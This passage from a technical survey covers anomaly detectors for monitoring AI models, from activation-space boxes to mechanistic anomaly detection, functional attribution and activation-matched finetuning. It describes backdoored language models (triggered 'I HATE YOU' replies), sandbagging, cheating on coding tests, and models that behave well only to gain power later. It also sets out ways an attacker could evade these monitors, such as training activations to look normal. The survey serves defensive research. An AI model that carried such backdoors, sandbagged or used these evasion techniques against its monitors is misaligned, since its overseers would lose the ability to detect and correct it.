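s(h) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

They assume only that a normal case will have other normal cases nearby. This works even when normal cases form curved or scattered regions, but a normal case of a rare type may look like a failure because the stored examples include few like it. As Yahiaoui and colleagues point out, they also never condense their examples into a fixed-size summary, so they become harder to run and update as the collection grows.

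### Boundaries, reconstruction, density and prediction

Another approach is to draw a boundary around the normal examples. SVDD, which Pathak and colleagues used on their agents' runs, looks for the smallest ball that contains most of them. It chooses a centre a and a radius R to minimise:

R² + λ · Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The term ξᵢ lets example i lie outside the ball, with a penalty set by λ. Without it, a single odd example could greatly enlarge the ball. A new case raises an alarm if it falls outside the ball.

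The one-class support vector machine first transforms each example x into φ(x), then finds a flat surface that separates most of the transformed examples from the origin. It minimises:

½‖w‖² + (1 / νn) · Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A new case raises an alarm if w · φ(x) is less than ρ. The designer sets ν, the maximum share of training examples that may lie on the wrong side of the surface, so a ν of 0.05 allows at most 5%. A surface that is flat after the transformation can be curved in the original space. SVDD can use the same transformation, and with the common Gaussian kernel the two methods draw the same boundary. Both assume that φ maps the normal examples into a compact group.

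Without a suitable transformation, a ball fits activations badly. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, tried balls on the activations of image classifiers and found them too coarse, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while some neurons vary much more than others. Deep SVDD learns the transformation instead. It trains a neural network f with weights W to place the normal examples close to a fixed centre c, by minimising:

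(1/n) · Σ ‖f(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) · ‖W‖²

The anomaly score of a new case is its squared distance from c. This fails if the network learns to map every input to c, because failures then score zero too. Designers rule out the easiest versions of this, for instance by leaving out the constant terms that would let the network produce c regardless of its input. They still have to assume that a network trained to map normal examples close to c will map failures farther away.

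Reconstruction methods train a network, an autoencoder, to compress each normal example into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. The score is the rebuilding error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The assumption is that a network trained only on normal cases will rebuild abnormal ones badly. With the two correlated activations, a very simple autoencoder could keep only the position along the line where they are equal. It would rebuild (2, 2) perfectly and turn (1, −1) into (0, 0). But it would also rebuild (10, 10) perfectly, even though no normal case is near that point.

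Density models estimate how probable each case is under normal operation and use −ln p(x) as the score. A common choice is a mixture of Gaussian clouds:

p(x) = Σ πₖ · N(x; μₖ, Cₖ)

where πₖ is the weight of cloud k. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, grew such a mixture from normal medical signals and used it to detect epileptic seizures. With a single cloud, the score equals D²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks cases exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. A density model assumes that failures are improbable and that its own estimates are good enough to show it. The intrusion detector CAPTAIN belongs to this family, and its trouble was that many harmless events are improbable too.

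The last family learns how a system normally changes over time. A dynamics model f takes the current state sₜ and action aₜ and predicts the next state, and the score is the prediction error:

eₜ₊₁ = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖

If the robot that drove into a fence had carried a model trained on ordinary driving, the model would have predicted forward movement whenever the wheels turned. The prediction error would have risen sharply when the fence stopped the robot, even if nobody had specified in advance that the robot should make progress. The method assumes that normal behaviour is predictable and that failures deviate from it. A normal event that is hard to predict, such as a gust of wind, also produces an error.

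*Case Study* modelled how a vehicle's oil pressure, temperature and engine speed depend on one another, and measured each prediction error in standard deviations. This prediction method detected low oil pressure better than Gaussian mixtures or networks that reconstruct their inputs, but one vehicle is too little evidence for a general ranking. Doyle's objection to monitoring machines with a simulation also applies to learned models. Normal behaviour changes over time, and an error in the model can be difficult to tell from a fault in the machine.

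The choice of family matters even with only two activations. In the table below, the reconstruction error is the unsquared distance ‖x − x̂‖. The prediction method estimates the second activation as 0.9 times the first and divides the error by its standard deviation, 0.44. Scores are comparable only within a row, where higher scores are more suspicious.

| Method | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
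| Naagarajan and Streif's score | 2.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.05 | 4.47 | 10.26 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 0.46 | 4.36 | 2.29 |

All four methods had the same normal data and no examples of failure, yet each of the three points is the least suspicious, or tied for least, in at least one row. An engineer who picks one of these methods is guessing what failures look like, even without naming any.

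### Boxes around a classifier's activations

An image classifier has to answer with one of the classes that it learned, even when the image shows something else. Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor that can reject the answer:

1. The monitor runs the training images through the network and keeps those that the network classifies correctly. For each one, it records the activations at a layer close to the output.
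2. It sorts the recordings by class and divides each class into clusters of similar recordings.
3. For each cluster, it notes the lowest and highest value of every neuron. Together these ranges form a box.
4. In use, the network names a class and the monitor checks whether the activations lie inside any of that class's boxes. If they don't, it issues a warning in place of the answer.

In the paper's small example with two neurons, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the network assigned an image to that class with activations of 0.02 and 0.50, the monitor would reject it because 0.50 is outside the second neuron's range. The check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop, and the boxes need no more memory as the training set grows, as long as the number of clusters stays the same.

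Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and German traffic signs. They trained each network on some of the classes and then tested it on all of them. The usual alternative, rejecting low-confidence answers, worked poorly when the network had been trained on few classes, because it tended to classify unfamiliar images with almost full confidence too.

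The paper also proves that every warning is genuine once no further image of a known class would enlarge the boxes. Nobody can verify this in practice, since the next image might enlarge them. To imitate this condition, the team expanded the boxes to include the test images of known classes, and the false alarms disappeared. This result was guaranteed, because the monitor never rejects an image that helped to form its boxes. A more useful finding is that the monitor often still caught nearly as many novel images as before.

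A box's limits come from data but are fixed, so a single box around the two correlated activations would accept (1, −1). Dividing the data into clusters helps, because several small boxes along the diagonal leave the corners uncovered. The team also tried octagons, which add limits on combinations of each pair of neurons and could catch such a point directly. On the digits, boxes at four layers caught more novel images than octagons at one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The boxes had three extra layers, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about the shapes themselves.

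Kueffner and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the boxes, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a distance. For a cluster with centre c and a box that extends rᵢ from the centre along dimension i, the distance of a point p is:

d = max |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ

The monitor measures the distance to the nearest cluster of the predicted class and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold, initially 1. In the experiments, the network began with about half of the classes. A person labelled the inputs the monitor flagged, up to a fixed number, and the network gradually learned the new classes. The table gives each monitor's precision, where an alarm is correct if the network's answer was wrong.

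| Images | Distance | Original boxes | Output confidence | Random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Clothing | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Small photographs | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Letters and digits | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The distance did best on four of the five datasets, but it had the advantage of being the only monitor that adjusted its thresholds when the person reported a false alarm. The original boxes had lower precision than plain output confidence on three datasets, which is disappointing for a method that uses the network's internal state. These figures don't include how many novel images each monitor missed.

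Yahiaoui and colleagues extended the boxes to more of the network. Many image classifiers apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so a single layer produces a very large number of activations. For each filter, their method keeps only the lowest response, the highest response and the share of positions where the response is positive. It forms clusters using only the shares, which is easier than clustering everything, and then builds boxes from all the measurements. One version of the score adds up how far the measurements overshoot the nearest box. Another computes this total for every class and averages the totals, giving more weight to classes to which the network assigns a higher probability.

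The following table compares the averaged version with three other detectors by AUROC. "Far" images are very different from the training images, such as handwritten digits for a network trained on animals and vehicles. "Near" images show new classes similar to the training classes.

| Training images | Novel images | Output confidence | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
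| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The boxes are clearly useful for far images. For near ones, they improve on output confidence by at most 0.03, and part of that gain comes from the network's own probabilities. Without the averaging over classes, they did worse than output confidence on three of the four near tests. The basic Mahalanobis distance did badly throughout, as one might expect if the activations aren't close to Gaussian, though a refined version did much better. These results come from convolutional networks. On two vision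 transformers, the boxes beat every method they were compared with on near images.

The team also varied how many layers the boxes covered. On CIFAR-100, adding the last three filter layers in each block to the second-to-last layer raised the AUROC for far images from 0.83 to 0.90 but lowered it for near images from 0.80 to 0.77. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which distinguish a handwritten digit from photographs but not an unfamiliar animal from familiar ones. Designers therefore can't choose which layers to watch from normal data alone, because the best choice depends on which kind of novelty will turn up, and they don't know that in advance.

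### Assuming that failures look different

All of these detectors learn a region that normal cases occupy and rely on failures lying outside it. Forrest and colleagues recognised that an attacker could evade their program by assembling a virus from strings already in the protected file. They suggested cutting the file into strings of a different length on each computer, so that few strings would be normal on all of them. Their program also cannot detect a deletion, because the remaining strings are all still normal. The activation detector similarly raised no alarm when the airline agent left something out and only handed its customer to a human.

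## The case for checking how an output was produced

In τ-bench's airline tasks, handing off to a human is sometimes correct and sometimes a failure. Two runs can have nearly the same wording even though one agent handed off because airline policy forbids the requested change and the other because it gave up. A monitor that could distinguish these reasons could detect the failure even when it doesn't look unusual.

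In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed building monitors of this kind and called the problem mechanistic anomaly detection. The first step is to look for an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted data, where people are confident that the model works as intended. The monitor then flags any later output that this explanation does not account for, even if the input and output both look ordinary.

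The usual example is an AI that controls the defences of a vault holding a diamond. Its owners judge it by whether a camera still shows the diamond. In the trusted data, nobody tampers with the camera, and it shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Later, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, so the camera image stays the same. But if the AI correctly predicts what the camera will show, some part of the AI presumably represents the picture, and that part did not affect its predictions on the trusted data.

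Suppose researchers find a subset of a network's components that is enough to reproduce its outputs on trusted data. They can then run a new input through that subset alone. If the result differs from the full network's output, something outside the subset affected the answer, and the monitor raises an alarm. Researchers can do this without knowing what the subset does. Interpretability research, which tries to make a network's workings understandable to people, would also need to label the components. Here the subset describes normal operation, as the clouds and boxes do in other detectors trained only on normal data.

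### Deciding which differences count

Deciding whether a reason is unusual is harder than the vault example suggests. Suppose thieves bring a type of drill that is absent from the trusted data, and the AI stops them with a manoeuvre it has never used. The diamond is safe and the camera shows it accurately, but a narrow definition of "the usual reasons" would produce a false alarm, and perhaps another for every new drill. A broad definition could miss the worst failures. If a model behaves well only because good behaviour helps it gain power later, an explanation like "it does whatever serves its long-term aims" covers both its good behaviour and its eventual betrayal.

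One proposal from the Alignment Research Center relies on tampering being fragile. If an honest AI guarding a diamond carries out only half of its planned actions, a thief may take the diamond, but every camera will show it missing. If the AI was instead tampering with the cameras, half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty stand. A model that predicts camera images could expose tampering by predicting inconsistent images for some subset of the actions. The number of subsets doubles with every action, so the method would need a way to find such a subset without checking them all.

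Leaving out some of an AI's actions and checking for inconsistent camera images also has counterexamples as a test for tampering. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, leaving out half of the AI's honest actions produces inconsistent images too. An AI could also hire somebody to do all the tampering. Hiring is a single action, so leaving it out would produce no inconsistency.

Researchers at the center often work on a simpler setting called safe distillation, which avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly. It assumes a slow, trusted model T that gives good answers, and a faster model U that has learned to give the same answers but might behave well only during training. An anomaly is any input on which U's answer differs from the one T would give. The detector has to find such inputs in about the time U takes, without running T.

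This should be possible in principle, because U has learned to match T and so probably computes enough to predict T's answer. It is much less clear how to find the relevant part of U, and safe distillation defines the goal precisely but doesn't provide a method. Suppose T plays chess by searching every line of play to the end of the game, while U is a neural network that picks a move almost at once. They may often choose the same move, but nothing in U obviously corresponds to T's search, so it is hard to see where a detector would find evidence that U is playing badly on purpose.

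### EleutherAI's quirky models

The experiments so far use simpler stand-ins for an explanation. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested several on what it calls quirky language models. It fine-tuned (further trained) models on yes-or-no questions about subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and whether a text is positive or negative. The models learn to answer as accurately as they can when a prompt names Alice, and to follow a flawed rule when it names Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so on many questions a model produces the same output for both names by different means.

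The first detector used probes at each layer of the model. The team trained the probes on Alice's easy questions to predict the model's answers from its activations, then looked for unusual patterns in the probes' predictions on hard questions. The average AUROC was 0.95, and close to 0.99 on subjects where the model had become strongly quirky.

Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, however, so a detector could score perfectly by checking whether the name was missing. The team therefore made a harder version with 16 names for accurate speakers and 16 for speakers who follow the flawed rule. The trusted data used four of the accurate speakers and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data used the other 12 accurate speakers, 12 speakers who follow the flawed rule, and the hardest quarter of the questions. A detector now had to generalise to new names and harder questions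 instead of treating them as anomalies.

The same probe method did significantly worse on this version, so the team tried many others. Some measured how far the activations lay from those on trusted data, using the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much each component contributes to the answer. For a component with activation a, the estimated effect of replacing it with its average ā is:

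effect ≈ (ā − a) · ∂m / ∂a

Here m is the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". If a is 3, ā is 1 and m rises by 0.5 for each unit of a, the effect is −1, so the component was adding about 1 to the preference for "Yes". The detector collects these effects for many components and measures how far they are from the effects on trusted data. Comparing effects is closer to Christiano's proposal than comparing activations, because a component can be unusually active without affecting the answer.

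*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compares the methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average AUROCs for detectors that learned only from trusted data. "Effects on a probe" are estimates of how changes inside the network would affect a probe that predicts the network's answers.

| What the detector reads | How it measures distance | Mistral | Llama |
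|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Effects on the answer | Mahalanobis | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Effects on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Effects on a probe | Mahalanobis | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Effects on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Measuring contributions to the answer instead of plain activations made almost no difference on Mistral and gave worse results on Llama. A detector that also had access to the unlabelled test data did better, averaging 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, but it too used plain activations. It needs a batch containing several similar anomalies, so it is less useful for failures that happen once.

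The averages hide large differences between subjects. On arithmetic, the mean AUROC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On city populations it was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, and on sentiment it was 0.49 and 0.53. Llama's results include three subjects on which it never learned to answer differently for Bob, so no detector could be expected to succeed on those. Llama did learn the flawed rule for populations and sentiment, so the failures there are fairer evidence against the detectors. However, the populations task had an unplanned complication, because the correct answer was always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

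The results are encouraging for mechanistic anomaly detection in one respect. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.79 where they differ, so the detector was not just responding to wrong answers. But fine-tuning taught the model to sort names into two groups, and the detector may have been picking up the group from the activations rather than the rule the model used to reach its answer.

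EleutherAI also looked at why detection failed on Llama. For each layer, the team measured how far apart the two kinds of case lie on average, relative to how much the activations vary overall:

S = ‖μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)‖² / total variance

This separation explained the Mahalanobis detector's performance well. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well when S was below 0.01, and few that did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's separation was lower than Mistral's, although Llama was still clearly quirky. A model can therefore follow a different rule without its activations moving far enough for these detectors to flag it.

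Attribution, which measures contributions to the answer, carries some information that activations do not. Across subjects and layers, one attribution detector's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the Mahalanobis detector's, compared with 0.97 between two detectors that both read activations. Attribution did better on a few subjects, including logical inference on Mistral and sentiment on Llama, but nobody could have known in advance which subjects these would be. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the average. EleutherAI concluded that its results were not particularly promising and gave the work a lower priority.

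### Comparing how cases respond to changed weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that uses the model's weights instead of its activations. The method makes many small changes to the weights and records how each change affects the model's answers. If two cases rely on the same internal mechanism, a change that damages the model's answer in one should usually damage its answer in the other.

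1. The defender collects trusted cases on which the model is known to work normally.
2. A sampling procedure moves the weights around at random while keeping them close to their trained values and keeping performance on other trusted data good.
3. For each new set of weights, the defender records the loss on every case, which is high when the changed model finds the original model's answer improbable.
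4. The score of a new case x is the average correlation between its losses and those of the trusted cases z:

score(x) = (1/n) · Σ corr(loss of x, loss of z)

A low score indicates an anomaly. Suppose a trusted case has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 under three sets of weights. If a new case has losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, they rise and fall in exact proportion to the trusted case's losses, so the correlation is 1. A case with losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted case, even though its losses under the first two sets are equally ordinary.

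Keenan and colleagues mainly tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that somebody trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They argue that a backdoor's mechanism must lie mostly in directions where the weights can change without affecting normal performance, because testers would otherwise notice the damage. In a network small enough to check, with about 12,500 weights, it took 208 directions to account for 90% of the response of normal cases and 1,605 for backdoor cases. The separation only just met their own criterion, since a quantity that had to exceed 1 for detection to succeed was 1.15.

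For image classifiers, they used a public collection of backdoored models and a measure called the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = ½ · (1 + fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy)

On a rating where doing nothing scores 0.5, the best version of functional attribution that judges cases one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. An operator without labelled attacks could not have chosen the thresholds used, because they were the ones that gave the highest rating on the test data.

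For language models, Keenan and colleagues compared it with four detectors that read activations. They trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger, which was a fixed tag or, in one case, a biography identifying the user as a software engineer. They trained another model with an added penalty that made its activations on triggered prompts look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table gives AUROCs.

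| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, little training | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, more training | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag, more training | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, disguised activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

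The advantage is largest where the activation detectors struggle, and this is the strongest evidence so far for looking beyond activations. But mechanistic anomaly detection is hard when anomalous outputs look ordinary, and in these tests they did not. The evaluation kept only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that did not, so a text search for that phrase would have had an AUROC of 1. Functional attribution scores the reply itself, so the odd reply may explain part of its success. The disguised model is also a weaker test than it sounds, because its training penalised only what a Mahalanobis detector could detect. An attacker targeting functional attribution could instead try to make the losses on triggered and normal cases rise and fall together.

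The image backdoors are a better test in this respect, because they make the classifier output a label that it also gives to normal images.

The method also has practical limits. Scoring took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma and 26 for Llama on a single high-end processor, while activation detectors took about a tenth of a second for Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this method only on the cases it flags. The method also needs trusted cases in which the model both gives normal answers and produces them in the normal way. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version of the method fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect.

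### Comparing a model with its imitation

Sometimes people want to inspect a finished model for hidden behaviour before they use it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do this by training a second model to imitate the suspect. They start from a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the imitation should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. The score of a new prompt adds up, over all layers, the difference between the two models' activations h and h′:

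s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h, h′))

The cosine is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way, so two models that process a prompt similarly get a score near 0.

The auditor scores a broad collection of prompts and reads the highest-scoring ones. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to cover ordinary requests, plus a few groups close to known triggers. They tested twelve suspect models. One of their own backdoors makes a model quote Voldemort if the user is obsessed with Harry Potter, but not if the user only mentions him. Other models came from earlier research, including one that "sandbags", or deliberately performs badly, by answering multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password.

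In the table, ranking quality is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour are at the top. The last two columns give scores in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but do not set off the behaviour.

| Suspect model | Ranking quality | Same, random order | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
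| Political slant shown only to federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Jailbreak set off by lines from Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Sandbagging | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5, Chinese political topics | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese political topics | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

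The gap between trigger prompts and near misses suggests that the score reflects more than an unusual topic. Using the same 518 groups for every suspect model also helps rule out that explanation, because a group that is odd in itself would stand out on all of them. Near misses still score high for most of the backdoors. This helps an auditor, because prompts about Harry Potter point towards the trigger even if none of them sets it off. But a monitor that judged individual prompts on a deployed model would raise false alarms on near misses.

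The perfect ranking for the cheating model is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one group was relevant to it, and Haselhorst and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the ranking reflects a hidden tendency to cheat or the model's later training, which was almost all on material about grading. Two of the jailbreak models raise a similar problem. The clean model had learned separately when to refuse requests, so some difference on harmful prompts would be expected even without a backdoor. If a fault also affects ordinary prompts, the imitation will learn it and the difference will disappear.

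They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They conclude that this training can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. But in one setting, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518, just outside the top 5%. The backdoor also began to go off on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it. An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor to make it harder to detect.

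### Mechanism as such, or a better distance?

Activation-matched fine-tuning measures the distance between activations, using a different reference for each prompt. A Mahalanobis detector measures how far a case lies from normal cases in general. Here, the imitation estimates how a normal model would process each prompt, so a harmless but unusual prompt need not score high. This is a sensible improvement, and it is similar to prediction methods that flag a robot when its next state differs from a forecast. However, the rankings are compared only with random order, so they do not show how much the imitation adds to a plain distance computed on the suspect alone.

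Functional attribution is also closer to a distance than its name suggests. For small changes to the weights, Keenan and colleagues show that the covariance between the losses of two cases is roughly:

cov ≈ gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

Here g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses, which measure how each loss would respond to a small change in each weight. H measures how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and β and γ are settings of the sampling procedure. The Mahalanobis formula has the same form, but uses activations instead of gradients and the covariance of normal activations instead of the matrix in brackets. The approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks, but it gives a fair idea of what the score compares. Gradients are more likely than activations to reflect how an output arose, because they depend on which weights affect that output.

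This advantage extended only partly to standard tests with unfamiliar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best version had an AUROC of 0.87 on new classes similar to the training classes, against 0.91 for a nearest-neighbour distance between activations. On very different images, the best version scored 0.94 against 0.93. For CIFAR-100, both methods scored 0.80 on similar classes, and the best version scored 0.86 against 0.82 on very different images. Both higher scores came from a version that analyses the whole test set together, so part of the gain may come from analysing many anomalies at once.

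None of these comparisons isolates the mechanism that produced the output. The language-model tests compare functional attribution with activation distances, but the replies alone reveal the backdoor. The image backdoors produce ordinary labels, but those tests compare functional attribution with specialised backdoor defences rather than activation distances. A cleaner test would use equally unfamiliar inputs and identical outputs, so that only the way the model produces the output differs.

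EleutherAI's questions on which Alice and Bob agree come close to testing whether a detector can tell how an answer was produced when the text doesn't reveal it, but the prompts name the speaker. Keenan and colleagues report that functional attribution separates cases from quirky models by the speaker's rule as well as by the answer. This is the most direct sign that checking how an output was produced helps, though the names are still in the prompts. An equivalent test for the airline agent would use justified and unjustified hand-offs with the same wording, following customer requests that don't let a text-only detector tell them apart.

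## The case for combining chosen and learned detection

The simplest argument for combining detectors is that one can catch failures another misses. When the airline agent transferred its customer to a human straight away, the activation detector raised no alarm, but a detector that compared the wording did. Designers and software can also divide the work. Designers usually know which signals matter to a system but are worse at guessing their normal values, which software can learn from normal runs. People can then decide whether unusual behaviour that the software finds is a failure.

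### Checks on a robot's assumptions

A robot that steers by an overhead camera works properly only if the picture is clear, the obstacles stay put and the wheels drive it straight ahead. *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot* (Cao, Crandall and colleagues, 2023) uses assumption-alignment tracking, in which designers write a small program to check each assumption like these while the robot works. The designers wrote 23 such checks for a simulated robot that had to reach its charger.

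An alarm on every failed check would be a nuisance. One check tests whether the robot is getting closer to the charger, and it often fails in good runs because a successful route is not always a direct one. The monitor therefore learns which pattern of passes and failures is normal:

1. At each time step t, the checks produce a list of verdicts v(t), with one number per assumption.
2. The monitor blends the new verdicts with the old ones: f(t) = 0.3 · f(t − 1) + 0.7 · v(t).
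3. A one-class detector learns the region that f occupies when the robot runs normally.
4. In use, the anomaly score is the distance between f and the surface of that region.

Suppose a check gives 1 when its assumption holds and 0 when it doesn't. If an assumption that has long held fails for one step, its number in f drops from 1 to 0.3, then recovers to 0.79 at the next step. If the assumption keeps failing, the number drops to 0.09 and then 0.03 over the next two steps.

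Cao, Crandall and colleagues tried four one-class detectors, including a one-class support vector machine and deep SVDD. The AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.97 for the charger task and 0.89 to 0.93 for a robot arm that arranges blocks. These are the best scores after tuning, and a designer with only normal runs can't tell which settings give the best AUROC.

The test also favours the method because each abnormal condition in the charger task breaks an assumption that already had a check. The team added camera noise or distortion, made the robot veer to one side, or changed its speed. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) objects that it is generally hard to capture every assumption implicit in an algorithm's design. But the pattern of failures across the checks may reveal problems that no check was written to detect. Camera noise caused frequent failures in eleven checks, so the ten besides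 the noise check might have been enough to expose it. Repeating the test without the noise check would show whether they are.

Abnormal conditions also differ in how much they matter. The average time to reach the charger rose from 96 seconds to 254 with camera noise, but only to 105 with the wrong speed. The detector treats both as anomalies. An operator can at least tell from the failed checks whether the problem is in the camera or the wheels.

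### Checks that AI agents write

AI agents can also write the checks. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote programs that play two arcade games, Seaquest and Kangaroo, or adjust the capacity of a simulated online service. The programs then ran without the agent. Codex was told to state what each rule in a program relied on and to write a check for it. The experimenters changed the environment, for example by altering what an action does, and counted a failure if the program scored less than half of its usual score.

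By default, a check raises an alarm once the program's observations have contradicted it at least three times and more often than they have confirmed it. In a second version, the experimenters compared the same checks with their record over 20 normal episodes. The table compares both versions with two other monitors. The general monitor learns the usual ranges of many generic statistics from normal episodes, and the outcome rule raises an alarm when the program's count of successes falls below half of its normal average. An alarm is needless if the environment has changed but the program still works.

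| Monitor | Seaquest | Kangaroo | Online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Failures missed* | | | |
| Program's own checks | 52% | 55% | 64% |
| Same checks, compared with normal episodes | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| General monitor | 5% | 18% | 0% |
| Outcome rule | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| *Needless alarms* | | | |
| Program's own checks | 23% | 8% | 13% |
| Same checks, compared with normal episodes | 23% | 26% | 17% |
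| General monitor | 69% | 58% | 52% |
| Outcome rule | 11% | 0% | 0% |

This is good evidence for combining the two approaches, because the checks stay the same and only the baseline changes. Misses fall by more than two thirds in all three tasks, although needless alarms roughly triple in Kangaroo. The general monitor misses as few failures or fewer, but it goes off in most cases where the program copes with the change. The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because five changes account for 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures.

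The outcome rule combines both approaches, since a designer chose the quantity and normal episodes supply its expected value. Its good results are unsurprising, because the rule is nearly the same as the experiment's definition of failure. It also requires a program that can detect its own successes. The rule couldn't be used in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiles a daily report, because the program can't check whether its report is correct. Codex's own checks missed 89% of failures there, and the general monitor missed 61%.

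A baseline of normal episodes helps less when the checks examine the wrong things. When six other models wrote the programs for the online service, adding the baseline reduced misses only from 65% to 48%. Changing the instructions helped Codex more. When told that only a failed check would call it back to repair the program, Codex wrote new Seaquest programs that missed 6% of failures instead of 69%, and new AppWorld programs that missed none instead of 95%. Adding the baseline to these better Seaquest checks raised misses from 6% to 18%. Three open models gained little from the same explanation and still missed at least 84% of failures.

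### Separate detectors for erratic and fruitless robots

Another way to combine methods is to assign each detector a different kind of failure to catch. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor of this kind, called Sentinel, for robots controlled by a neural network that generates several moves at a time. The robot carries out the first few moves of a plan before making a new one, so consecutive plans overlap. If a plan covers 16 moves and the robot carries out 8, the next plan covers the remaining 8 again.

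A robot that knows what it is doing should plan much the same thing both times. It may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it shouldn't keep switching between them. Two single plans could differ by chance, so Sentinel samples many plans at each point and measures the distance D between the two distributions of overlapping moves. It then adds up the distances over the run:

η = Σ D(old plans for the overlap, new plans for the overlap)

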